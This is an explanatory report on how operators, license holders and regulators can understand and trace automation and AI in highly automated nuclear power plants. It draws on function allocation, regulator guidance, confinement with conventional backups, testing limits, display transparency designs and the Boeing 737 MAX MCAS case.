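# Comprehensibility and traceability of automation in highly automated nuclear power plants

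## What comprehensibility and traceability ask of plant automation

Automatic equipment already does much of the work of running a nuclear power plant. Owners want to automate more, largely to save money, because operations and maintenance are the biggest cost of running many American plants. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, starts from this aim and names two conditions for running a highly automated plant safely. The first is comprehensibility, which means that operators can understand and predict what the automation does. The second is traceability, which means that when the automation fails, the organisation licensed to run the plant and the regulator can establish how and why, so that the failure does not happen again.

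### How a plant is run

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, pumps push hot water from the reactor through thousands of tubes inside a tall vessel called a steam generator. Water outside the tubes boils, and the steam goes to the turbine. If the level of this water falls too far, the reactor starts to lose its normal way of getting rid of heat, and if it rises too far, water gets into the steam line and can damage the turbine. To keep the level near a target, a controller compares the two and opens or closes the valve that lets in fresh water (feedwater). Other controllers do the same for pressure, temperature and flow elsewhere in the plant.

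The protection system is separate from all of these so that a faulty controller cannot disable the shutdown. It rarely acts. It measures the important quantities on several independent channels, commonly four. If enough channels show that a quantity has passed its limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. It can also start emergency cooling.

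Operators supervise the plant from a control room around the clock, and written procedures cover most of their work, including startup, alarm response and emergencies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines and licenses operators individually. Reactor operators handle the controls, a senior operator directs them, and the crew rehearses rare events on a simulator. Engineers use the term control loop for all the functions, human and automatic, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The loop includes the level controller and the operator who switches it to manual, but not the clerk who files the maintenance record.

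Newer automation takes on parts of the crew's own work. Skraaning and colleagues describe two examples from the Idaho laboratory. Computer-based procedures keep the operator's place, check that the operator has the right component, do the calculations and enable only the steps that apply. An operator support system monitors the plant, diagnoses faults and recommends a response, but leaves the action to the crew. An AI adviser of this sort would use the plant's sensor readings to identify the most likely fault and suggest a response. Skraaning and colleagues leave open how much operators need to know about how these systems work.

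### What the two definitions require

Under the Idaho definition of comprehensibility, the automation's behaviour should be understandable and predictable so that operators can rely on it appropriately. The level controller shows why this is hard to achieve. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure in the steam generator drops, the bubbles already in the water expand, and the measured level rises even though the vessel is losing water. Because of this effect, called swell, a controller that used the level alone would close the feedwater valve when it should open it. Designers therefore also give the controller measurements of steam flow and feedwater flow, so it opens the valve while the displayed level is still rising.

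An operator who has never heard of swell sees the controller raising a level that is already high. They may well switch to manual and close the valve, which soon causes a real shortage of water. Appropriate reliance here means leaving the controller alone, but with a failed level sensor it means taking over quickly, and the two situations can look much alike to the operator for the first half minute. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, make the general point in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that both too much and too little trust in automation lead to errors or needless interventions.

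Traceability also requires knowing how and why an event happened. A record that the level reached its lower limit at 14:02 and the reactor shut down gives only the outcome. To know how it happened, an investigator needs to establish which reading went wrong first, how the controller responded, and what the crew did next. The reason might be a sensor that drifted because the calibration interval was too long. Because the definition of traceability includes preventing a recurrence, an inquiry in practice has to continue until it reaches something that somebody can change.

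Skraaning and colleagues define each goal in one sentence and give no measure for either. Nearly all the rest of their report is about what operators should see. They say little more about traceability, though they do ask how developers can achieve both goals when the nature of the technology works against them.

### Who needs what

Three parties depend on these two goals, and an explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

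Operators have seconds or minutes to decide whether the automation is doing the right thing, whether it will continue to, and whether to step in, so a rough answer within that time is more useful to them than a complete one later. The license holder, the organisation responsible for the plant's safety, can spend weeks investigating a failure, but it must find a cause it can remove, such as a faulty part, a software error or an inadequate procedure. A finding that "the model made an error" does not identify such a cause. The regulator should not have to take the license holder's word for what happened, so it needs evidence that its own staff can check, in addition to whatever the law requires the license holder to report. It also needs to know whether other plants have the same equipment.

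Engineers outside the nuclear industry have similarly divided transparency by audience. Skraaning and colleagues describe P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems planned by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its working group listed users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public, and aimed to set measurable, testable levels of transparency for each group. This longer list shows why describing a system as transparent means little without specifying the audience.

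### Why one goal does not deliver the other

Comprehensibility and traceability are separate goals, because a system can be open enough for investigators without being open enough for operators. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are good evidence of this. The aircraft carried software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Skraaning and colleagues recount that a malfunctioning sensor triggered it in both accidents. Boeing had deliberately kept MCAS out of sight by omitting it from the flight crew manual and the transition training, and the pilots ended up fighting a system they had no means of understanding. Investigators could later use the record to trace the chain from the faulty sensor through the software to the stabiliser.

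The case also shows how demanding the Idaho definition of traceability is, because its whole purpose in finding out what happened is to prevent a recurrence. The second aircraft crashed less than five months after the first, and a false sensor reading again triggered the same software. What was learned from the first crash had not yet prevented another.

The reverse failure, in which a system is comprehensible but not traceable, is less dramatic and probably more common. An experienced crew may know precisely how an old analogue level controller behaves. If a loose connection disturbs the controller's output for a few seconds, the level can drop, the reactor can shut down, and the fault can then disappear. If the plant recorded only the level, and only once a minute, the license holder cannot tell the loose connection from a sticking valve or a bad sensor. It can replace all three, but it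 will not know whether that fixed the problem.

An AI adviser could produce the same result. Suppose it gives a wrong diagnosis in plain words, and the crew understands its reasoning. If the supplier updates the model before investigators arrive, and nobody has kept the old version or the exact readings it used, the investigators can't run the case again.

The two goals share some equipment, since displays and records draw on the same sensors. But a screen that showed everything an investigator might later want would overwhelm the crew.

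### Automation, autonomy and the highly automated plant

Automation follows rules set in advance. The protection system does, and so does the level controller, even when swell makes its response look wrong. An autonomous system can respond to situations it was not programmed for, which makes a large difference to comprehensibility. The crew can learn in training what automation will do if the steam flow doubles, because the answer is in a design document. For an autonomous system there may be no such document, and even the designers may have to guess how it will respond.

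Automation and autonomy are not synonyms for AI. A language model that searches the plant's files uses AI but has no autonomy over the plant. A reactor can change its own power without an operator's input while following fixed rules. In September 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. Such adjustment does not require a system that can improvise.

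In the new reactor designs now approaching licensing, "highly automated" mainly means that people do less by hand. Many of these reactors have passive safety features, which cool the core by gravity, natural circulation or similar effects, without pumps or prompt operator action. Morrow and Hughes Green expect crews to perform few manual actions in routine operation and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and managing exceptions. Some developers plan to run several reactors from one control centre, possibly far from all of them. A remote crew would have to rely on its displays alone, whereas operators of older plants could also notice trouble from a vibration or a change in sound.

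The NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, finalised in 2026, classifies plants partly by the operator's role. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", operators must act to bring an accident to a safe end. In a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", they don't have to. Comprehensibility arguably matters less in a self-reliant facility during the accidents its designers foresaw, but it probably still matters during others. Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish designs in which the operator can do little more than press a basic shutdown control from highly autonomous designs whose operators may still have to step in when something unanticipated happens. Operators of the highly autonomous designs must understand the automated actions and anticipate their limits, after long stretches with nothing to do. In today's plants, low engagement is already followed by sudden spikes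 in mental demand, and Morrow and Hughes Green expect this pattern to become more pronounced. Crews would need to understand the automation less often but would find it harder each time.

The need for traceability does not shrink in the same way. With fewer witnesses, more depends on what the equipment recorded. Knowledge may also shift from license holders to vendors. Morrow and Hughes Green note that developers or vendors may lead the training for new plants, and that splitting responsibilities between vendors and license holders can strain institutional knowledge. A license holder in that position would have to find the cause of a failure in software that another company wrote and understands better.

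### Where AI stands in late 2026

American nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly, mostly for paperwork. AI tools have been offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Much of this adoption involves the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) developed with industry bodies and opened to the whole North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Staff ask NIVA questions in plain language, and it answers from industry documents, citing the source records. It also searches operating experience, the industry's shared accounts of what has gone wrong at other plants. A troubleshooting function is in development. Atomic Canyon's chief executive told Axios (*The nuclear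 industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that he sees no way for the industry to meet its growth goals without generative AI to stretch its workforce. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the shortage of engineers that Axios describes is real.

World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the company announced an installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024, supposedly the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. It was meant to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. Other tools sort condition reports, where staff log every defect from a leaking pipe to a broken office chair. Reviewing these reports and deciding which ones matter takes experienced people tens of hours and costs the industry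 hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. MIRACLE, a tool from an Idaho laboratory, automates part of that review.

None of this directly controls plant equipment. The Spectrum article states that NIVA and the language models of a rival supplier, Nuclearn, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That fits the rest of the public record on how the American fleet is controlled, but it somewhat understates the influence these tools can have. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines live sensor data with work history and procedures to diagnose equipment faults and help staff manage alarms in real time. The company says the product is already in use at several plants and has significantly improved response time, but it gives no figures. According to the announcement, engineers receive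 the diagnosis and decide what to do, so the tool stays outside the control loop. But a real-time diagnosis can still influence what somebody does to the plant ten minutes later. In August, three weeks after that launch, Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced plans that include AI-assisted decision support for operators.

The closest real counterpart to the AI adviser comes from Argonne National Laboratory. Its tool, PRO-AID, finds faults by comparing plant data with physics-based models. A second program structures the reasoning, and a language model then explains it to the operators in plain words. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release claiming that the structure "acts to eliminate hallucinations", meaning fluent statements with no basis, though "reduce" would be a safer verb. The design is still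 interesting because operators get a plain explanation and an investigator could check the structured reasoning behind it. Argonne intended to offer the tool to new plants and was also looking at old ones, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

AI is also used well before a plant begins operating. Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor developer TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses it to check designs and to help with NRC permits (Cowboy State Daily, *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026). In the same article, Jackson Harter, a scientist at an Idaho laboratory, said AI gets a document 70 to 90 per cent of the way to completion and insisted that the expert who signs it remains responsible. Guerra and Khlaaf are much more concerned, and their *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) lists the use of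 generative AI in licensing among the risks to nuclear safety.

The use of AI for control is still limited to exercises and demonstrations. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to work through a hypothetical use of AI in real-time plant monitoring, and Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported the results in April. The Idaho laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are preparing PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. In its roadmap for this work, the Department of Energy promises explainable AI and a human in the loop, and aims to cut operating costs by more than half.

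It is unclear how much human involvement would remain. In December 2025 Rian Bahran, a senior official at the department, presented his vision of AI-run plants at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium. One of his slides estimated less than five per cent "human intervention during normal operations". 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, which covered the presentation, quotes a critic who called the claims on the slides "quite concerning". The five per cent estimate leaves out abnormal events, when a crew that has barely intervened for months would have to work out what the automation is doing and whether to stop it.

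## Deciding what the automation may do and what safety rests on

How hard the crew finds that depends largely on which tasks designers give the automation, years before the plant starts up, and on what they choose to protect the plant when the automation performs those tasks badly. These choices also determine how much comprehensibility and traceability the plant will need. An error in a document search leads someone to read the wrong page, whereas the crew has a few minutes to notice an error by a feedwater controller, and the license holder may have to explain a shutdown.

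### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers call this division of tasks function allocation. Many have started from a 1951 list by the American psychologist Paul Fitts that compares what people and machines do well. Machines respond quickly and precisely, repeat routine work, calculate, and do many things at once. People notice faint signals, improvise, generalise from examples and exercise judgement. Fitts also thought people were better at storing large amounts of information for a long time, a view that is now outdated. The list's bigger weakness is that it includes no procedure for dividing a job that needs both kinds of ability.

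In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed a procedure for dividing functions between machines and people. Designers list every function the plant needs and decide whether a machine must perform it, a machine would perform it better, people should perform it, or the two should share it. A machine must handle reactor protection, because the task demands more speed and consistency than people have. Long, repetitive tests are better automated. People should manage accidents that nobody foresaw, because nobody can write the specification for a machine to do it. Only the first category has a definite test, which is whether the task exceeds what people can do. The other decisions depend on judgement, so the group wanted designers to treat their first answers as provisional and check each one against the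 others.

The group also advised designers not to hand a task back to the operator when the automation fails. Tasks are usually automated because they were too much for a person, and whatever skill operators once had fades when they stop using it. Plants still rely on this kind of takeover. For example, an operator who takes over from the water-level controller has to control a level that at first moves the wrong way, perhaps with a sensor they no longer trust.

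More recent methods divide the work more finely. *Development of an Assessment Methodology That Enables the Nuclear Industry to Evaluate* (Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the Idaho laboratory, splits an operator's work into six mental functions: acquiring information, analysing it, interpreting the situation, planning, making a decision and carrying it out. An AI adviser would take over most of these and leave the crew to decide and act. Under the guide, a team making a simple, low-risk change can rely on operating experience, operators' preferences and expert judgement, but for a complex, high-risk change it works through every case in which the function will be used.

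When operators and automation share a task, designers still have to decide who has authority. The usual scale of levels of automation has ten steps, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. At level five, the automation acts only after the operator approves. At level six, it acts, informs the operator and leaves a limited time to intervene. A system that only recommends actions is somewhat lower on the scale.

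The NRC's guidance on function allocation is still based mainly on research the agency published in 1983. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all NRC staff, asked in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* whether later work should replace it. They screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. About 39 per cent of these described purely qualitative methods, which typically rely on expert discussion or operating experience. Another 24 per cent described quantitative methods, often using simulation and measures of human performance, and most of the rest mixed the two. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer. Keeping people in the loop was discussed in 111 of the sources, and the literature overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, around levels five and six. Many papers warned against automating everything that could be automated.

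Dickerson and colleagues also found that the sources on keeping people in the loop all favored dynamic over fixed allocation. In dynamic allocation, tasks move between person and machine as the workload changes. This might keep operators alert, but it gives them more to understand, because they must also know whether they or the machine currently has each task. Most of the papers recommended that the operator trigger each transfer, partly to avoid surprises.

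This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The review has not been peer reviewed, and it reports what researchers in several industries recommend, not effects measured in reactor control rooms. The team also skipped the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 hits, including terms for topics as central as function allocation. Checking the reference lists of the papers they kept added 44 sources but probably favoured work from the same schools of thought.

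The main gap the team identified is more convincing. Traditional methods divide tasks between people and machines, but in a new reactor a safety function may depend on people, software and the physics of the plant together. When a steam generator tube ruptures, for example, the protection system shuts the reactor down, the operators isolate the damaged steam generator, and natural circulation carries heat away from the core. Even natural circulation depends partly on people, since a maintenance worker may have left a valve in the wrong position months earlier.

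### Sorting AI systems by consequence and time

Function allocation determines who should do a task, but not how much proof a designer needs before giving the task to an AI system. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) approach this question in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) by sorting AI systems into four regions, based on how much a failure could affect safety or security and how much autonomy the system has.

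| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | Informs people, who decide | Searching plant documents |
| Two | Minimal or none | Acts with little or no human involvement | Adjusting office ventilation |
| Three | Potentially significant | Informs people, who decide | Helping to design or maintain a safety system |
| Four | Potentially significant | Acts with little or no human involvement | AI-optimised control or protection |

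The examples for regions three and four are the regulators' own, and the other two are illustrations.

Regions three and four differ mostly in how much time people have to check the AI's output. If an AI tool helps engineers design a safety system, they can spend months checking its output before construction. Safety can rest on that check, but it has to be rigorous, because an error it misses could remain hidden in the plant. If an AI system adjusts a control valve every second, a person could perhaps verify each adjustment, but not before the valve moves. Safety then has to rest either on the AI working properly or on something more robust that limits the damage when it doesn't.

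The AI adviser can change region from one fault to the next. It seems to belong in region three, because it recommends and the crew decides. But if the crew has two minutes to respond to a fault and an independent diagnosis would take ten, the operator presses the button without anyone having checked the advice, and the adviser is in effect working in region four. Habit can have the same effect. The three regulators warn that people who see an AI system perform well may stop monitoring it, and then they are no longer an effective backup.

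Systems in the low-consequence regions can also affect safety. The regulators imagine an AI tool that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. An engineer who classified the tool by its immediate output, a maintenance schedule, would miss these effects.

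The paper sets no requirements, and the regulators do not claim that their chart can quantify risk. They clearly prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can then analyse how it might fail and leave as few unknown failures as possible. They accept that AI may be the wrong choice for an otherwise straightforward task. If a designer does use AI, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. They think that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

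Simplicity also helps the crew. The regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and readily see when one malfunctions. Many modern AI systems have no such circuits to memorise.

### Where the AI sits in the control loop

An AI system may or may not have a simpler system to back it up, depending on its place in the plant. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Andreas Bye (2026), a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, works outwards from the equipment, starting with inner controllers such as the water-level controller. The safety loop, or protection system, lies outside them. Engineers traditionally secure this loop with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified. The industry has been sceptical of using even ordinary digital equipment there,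 and Bye doesn't think the safety loop is ready for AI.

The crew and its displays complete the control loop. AI could filter the flood of alarms that follows a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis or carry out parts of a procedure. Bye asks whether an adviser based on a language model would always have to be right, or whether it could propose causes for the crew to investigate. The answer matters for safety because a wrong suggestion wastes some time if the crew treats it as one possibility, but can send them to the wrong procedure if they treat it as the final diagnosis.

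Bye also considers AI that bypasses the control room and runs the plant by itself. He would judge it by the worst that could happen, so he can imagine it in a satellite or on the moon. He expects normal industrial plants, however, to keep needing some human oversight.

Offline uses, such as maintenance planning, design and searching reports of past events, are outside the loop. The users are mostly engineers with time to think, and the rules are lighter. Bye's research programme began using an early form of machine learning to check instruments in the 1990s. But offline work can leave hidden faults in the plant. Suppose an AI tool wrongly classifies a level sensor as needing no recalibration this year. Eight months later, the water-level controller acts on the drifting reading. The crew has to deal with a fault whose origin it cannot see, and investigators have to trace it back to a maintenance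 decision.

An offline tool can also move into the control loop without any change to its software. Bye gives the example of a system that engineers use to search past events and that is later connected to the control room to give live advice. He argues that once its output can influence operators' actions in real time, it needs the same scrutiny as any other source of advice in the loop.

### Confinement and conventional backup

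Bye's example of AI in the inner loop is a machine-learning controller that a speaker described at an NRC conference in 2024. It held the level of a tank in a chemical plant where a standard controller could not, and according to Bye, it worked perfectly once trained. That claim deserves some caution, because the programme for the session, NRC's *The Future of Nuclear*, lists the speaker as a marketing director at the automation supplier Yokogawa. The plant may well be the one in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, where the Japanese company ENEOS uses a Yokogawa AI system to control a distillation column. After a field test, the two companies reported that the system had needed no operator intervention and had cut steam consumption by 40 per cent.

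To use such a controller in a nuclear plant, Bye would first want confinement, meaning strict limits on what the controller can receive and do. For a steam generator, the designer might give it only the water level, the steam flow and the feedwater flow, with a conventional circuit to reject impossible readings. Its one output would be a valve position, and another conventional circuit would limit how far and how fast the valve could move. If the level left a set band, a standard controller would take over, and if the level kept falling, the protection system would shut down the reactor.

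Output limits work best when every output they allow is safe. No fixed limit achieves this for feedwater, because the right valve position depends on how much steam the turbine is drawing. A valve opening that is correct at 30 per cent power would slowly empty the steam generator at full power, and the limiting circuit would allow it. The limits slow the accident down, but safety depends on the shutdown.

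When engineers ask where the safety claim rests, they are asking which equipment the designer relies on to keep the plant safe, and with what reliability. Bye answers that the claim can rest on traditional systems alongside the AI. He cites *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which argues that using AI to control a hazardous system does not necessarily require the AI itself to be safe. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly think that engineers have been moving in the wrong direction, from the safe use of AI towards "safe AI". The idea has a precedent in the nuclear industry. IAEA experts noted in 1992 that when plants began to use software for protection, most kept a different, hardware-based system as a backup, because it was hard to prove that the software was reliable enough.

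The quality of the AI still matters even with a backup. Suppose the protection system fails once in every 10,000 demands. If a poor AI controller forces it to act once a year, the two fail together about once in 10,000 years. If the controller forces it to act ten times a year, they fail together about once in 1,000 years. The designer has moved most of the safety claim to the backup, but still has to show that the AI won't trigger it too often.

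The backup must also be independent of the AI controller. If the controller and the protection system read the same faulty sensor, that one fault can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The three regulators raise the possibility of such a failure across sites if several reactors use the same AI system. A mistake in its training would then be present at all of them.

### What testing can prove

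A designer who wanted safety to rest on the AI itself would have to show that it hardly ever fails. Testing is the obvious way, and the arithmetic is simple. If a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough flawless tests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

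n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, this is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong less than 6 times in 100 | 49 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 |
| Fails less than once in a million demands | about 3 million |

If each test were a ten-minute scenario run in real time on one simulator, 30,000 tests would take about seven months and three million would take 57 years. Allowing one failure would raise the number of tests needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the supplier retrains the model after a failure, the earlier results no longer describe the system in use, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

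The number of tests may not be the worst obstacle, since computers can run many simulations at once. The tests also have to be independent and representative of the demands that will actually arise in the plant. A thousand slightly different versions of the same sensor fault don't count as a thousand independent tests, and a simulator contains only the faults that somebody thought to model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of their safety. This is compatible with the formula, which gives a valid answer when its assumptions hold, because it is very hard to show that they hold for a complex AI system.

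Bye is more hopeful about a confined controller, which he thinks engineers can test for its intended use and then trust. Confinement makes testing much easier. A controller with three inputs, each divided into a hundred steps, has a million possible input combinations, and a computer could try them all. The number grows quickly if the controller also takes recent history into account. An adviser that reads 500 sensors, each either normal or abnormal, has about 10 to the power of 150 possible combinations. Bye adds that engineers can to some extent check that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, as ordinary software does, whereas language models can produce made-up information. Repeatability helps investigators, but a controller that passes this check can still make the same mistake every time.

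He also says that an AI engineer is happy with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates around "10E-6". He presumably means one in a million, although in E notation this is one in 100,000. He also gives no unit, which matters because one failure in a million hours of running is about one every 114 years, whereas a probability of one in a million per year is one failure in a million years.

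If the figure refers to each use, an adviser that is wrong six times in a hundred misses it by a factor of 60,000. The crew could not make up the difference by checking the advice, because it would have to miss no more than one wrong diagnosis in 60,000. But suppose the crew misses one in ten, and an independent conventional protection system behind it fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance that all three fail together is then 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or six in ten million, which meets the target. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the protection system. The calculation assumes that the three fail independently, which they might not if a bad sensor misled both the adviser and the crew.

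### Whether anyone needs to understand the inside

If safety rests on the limits and the backup, one could argue that nobody has to understand the model. Operators don't need to know the metallurgy of the magnets that hold the control rods, only that the rods drop when the current stops. Similarly, a crew would need to know only the range of outputs a confined controller can produce, not how it works inside. Designers would also not have to explain a neural network, which may be impossible.

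The crew still has to handle the consequences. In the feedwater example, the level can fall while every controller output stays within its limits. The operators then have a few minutes before the reactor shuts down to decide whether the controller is handling swell or failing. If the controller is a trained model, they may have no documented rule to judge it by. The three regulators therefore want designers who automate a task to pay attention to the monitoring task this leaves for people, especially with AI, whose limitations and faults are hard to identify reliably. After a shutdown, whatever its cause, the crew also has to bring the plant to a stable condition.

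Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. He concludes that AI should not enter the control loop without human oversight and control, and he does not claim that confinement can replace the crew. But he thinks an explanation should start much more from what the user needs the output for than from how the algorithm works.

That seems right for a confined controller. The crew has to know the controller's goal and limits, when the backup will take over and how to take manual control, but it can do without the model's internal calculations. The crew needs to know more when it has less time to act, so it needs to know much more for a steam generator at full power than for a slow tank with a large margin.

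Confining the model also improves traceability, but only up to a point. With three inputs and one output, the license holder can record all of the controller's inputs and outputs and so establish how the level fell, but may not be able to explain why the model produced that valve position. The license holder could still prevent a recurrence by replacing the model with a standard controller, if a standard controller can do the job. In Bye's chemical plant it could not, which is why the engineers had turned to machine learning.

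## Choosing how much of the automation operators should see

A designer could show the crew supervising a controller anything from a single light to every reading and calculation behind the valve position. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three designs, each matched to a depth of understanding. A seeing-into design aims for full comprehension by showing operators the automation's responsibilities, goals, inner workings and effects. A seeing-through design keeps the automation out of sight, so that operators seem to act directly on the plant and need only minimal comprehension. A translucent design aims for attainable comprehension, giving operators a simplified but useful rationale for automation that they cannot fully understand.

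| Design | Depth of understanding | What the crew might see of the water-level controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing-into | Full | Level, steam flow, feedwater flow, the health of each sensor and the calculation behind the valve position |
| Translucent | Attainable | A short message: valve opening because steam flow has risen, level should fall back shortly |
| Seeing-through | Minimal | The level and its target |

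The displays in the last column are examples. A designer can keep a controller off the screen and still explain it in training, which Boeing did not do with MCAS.

"Transparent" has opposite meanings in different fields. Human factors researchers call automation transparent when people can see how it works, whereas engineers of computer networks and remotely operated machines call it transparent when people don't notice it. Bye uses "seeing-through" in a third sense, to mean explaining the automation's purpose and the reasons for its conclusions. He thinks this may be possible for AI, whereas explaining its inner workings probably isn't. His sense is closest to a translucent design, though an engineer might misread it as advice to hide the AI.

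### The case for showing the automation

Operators can tell swell from a failed level sensor much more easily when steam flow and feedwater flow are on the same screen as the level. A jump in steam flow just before the level rises points to swell. If the level reading rises while steam flow is steady and the controller is cutting feedwater, a failed sensor is more likely. The main advantage of a seeing-into design is that the crew can check the automation's inputs against each other while there is still time to act.

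The best-known attempt to specify such a design is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues developed in an American military laboratory for people who work with intelligent software agents. At level one, the display shows the agent's goals and current actions. Level two adds its reasons, and level three adds the outcomes it projects. An AI adviser built on this model might recommend isolating one steam generator, give increased radiation in its steam line as the reason, and project that isolation will stop the release of radioactive steam. If the release continued after isolation, the crew would have a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

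Skraaning and colleagues object that designers have applied the model inconsistently, placing information that belongs to one level at another, or at two levels at once. The interfaces differ even when they come from the laboratory that developed the model. If one team treats an estimated probability as a reason and another treats it as a projection, their "level two" displays will contain different information, and we can learn little about one from an experiment on the other. The experimental results have been mixed, and nearly all come from military command and control. SAT is probably more useful as a reminder of what to consider than as a theory that predicts how a reactor crew will perform.

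A more concrete list comes from aviation. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that an interface should show the automation's state, its current targets, anything that limits its ability to reach them, and whether it is nearing the edge of its operating range. It should also show whether the data are valid, whether the situation is operationally reasonable, and how to intervene. For the level controller, showing whether the data are valid would reveal the bad sensor, and showing the limits would reveal that the feedwater valve is already fully open, so the controller cannot increase the flow any further.

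### The case for hiding it

A plant has so many controllers that if each one displayed its inputs, reasons and projections, the crew would struggle to find the one that mattered. Skraaning and colleagues think a radical seeing-into approach to advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators. They cite a 2009 experiment in a Norwegian control-room simulator in which such displays distracted crews from their main tasks. The risk of overload is a safety argument for hiding automation, and it gets stronger as plants automate more.

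Their example of hidden automation that works is electronic stability control in cars. When a car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to correct it. It saves thousands of lives a year. A display of its calculations would be useless to the driver, who has perhaps a second to react and cannot brake the wheels individually. If the system fails, a warning light comes on and the car can still be driven with ordinary care. The driver can therefore see whether the system is working, though not how it works. The pilots of the 737 MAX had much less information about their automation.

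Engineers can safely hide a stability controller because they understand how it works. The same goes for fly-by-wire, in which computers translate a pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish such systems from deep learning, whose inner workings are hidden because nobody can readily explain them. The two may look identical to an operator. But the argument for hiding automation depends on the automation being robust, and designers will find it much harder to show that a model is robust if they cannot explain it.

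### The case for a simplified account

Skraaning and colleagues added the translucent design to their scheme after reading the literature on explainable AI. Smarter algorithms have so far tended to be harder to understand, so an industry that insisted on full comprehension might have to refuse the most capable systems while its competitors adopted them. If it accepted minimal comprehension, crews would have to rely on those systems blindly. A simplified rationale would avoid both problems, provided that someone can work out what it should contain.

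In 2020 the group knew of no explicit framework for this. It suggested adapting the existing models for seeing-into designs, or starting from familiar relationships such as a rider with a horse or a hunter with a dog. A rider knows the horse's habits, what frightens it and how to stop it, without knowing anything about its nervous system. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a rider learns these things over hundreds of hours, whereas a crew might need an AI adviser in a real emergency once in a career. Most of the crew's experience with it would have to come from the simulator.

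Skraaning and colleagues want the rationale to help operators "justify and build trust" in opaque automation, but a rationale that builds trust does harm if the adviser is wrong. A better one would also show the crew the evidence against the diagnosis. For a leaking steam generator tube, it could list the readings that fit a leak, the one that doesn't, and what the crew should see in the next few minutes if the diagnosis is right.

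### What Boeing kept from the pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, explains how these engines led to MCAS. They changed the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS addressed both requirements by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack.

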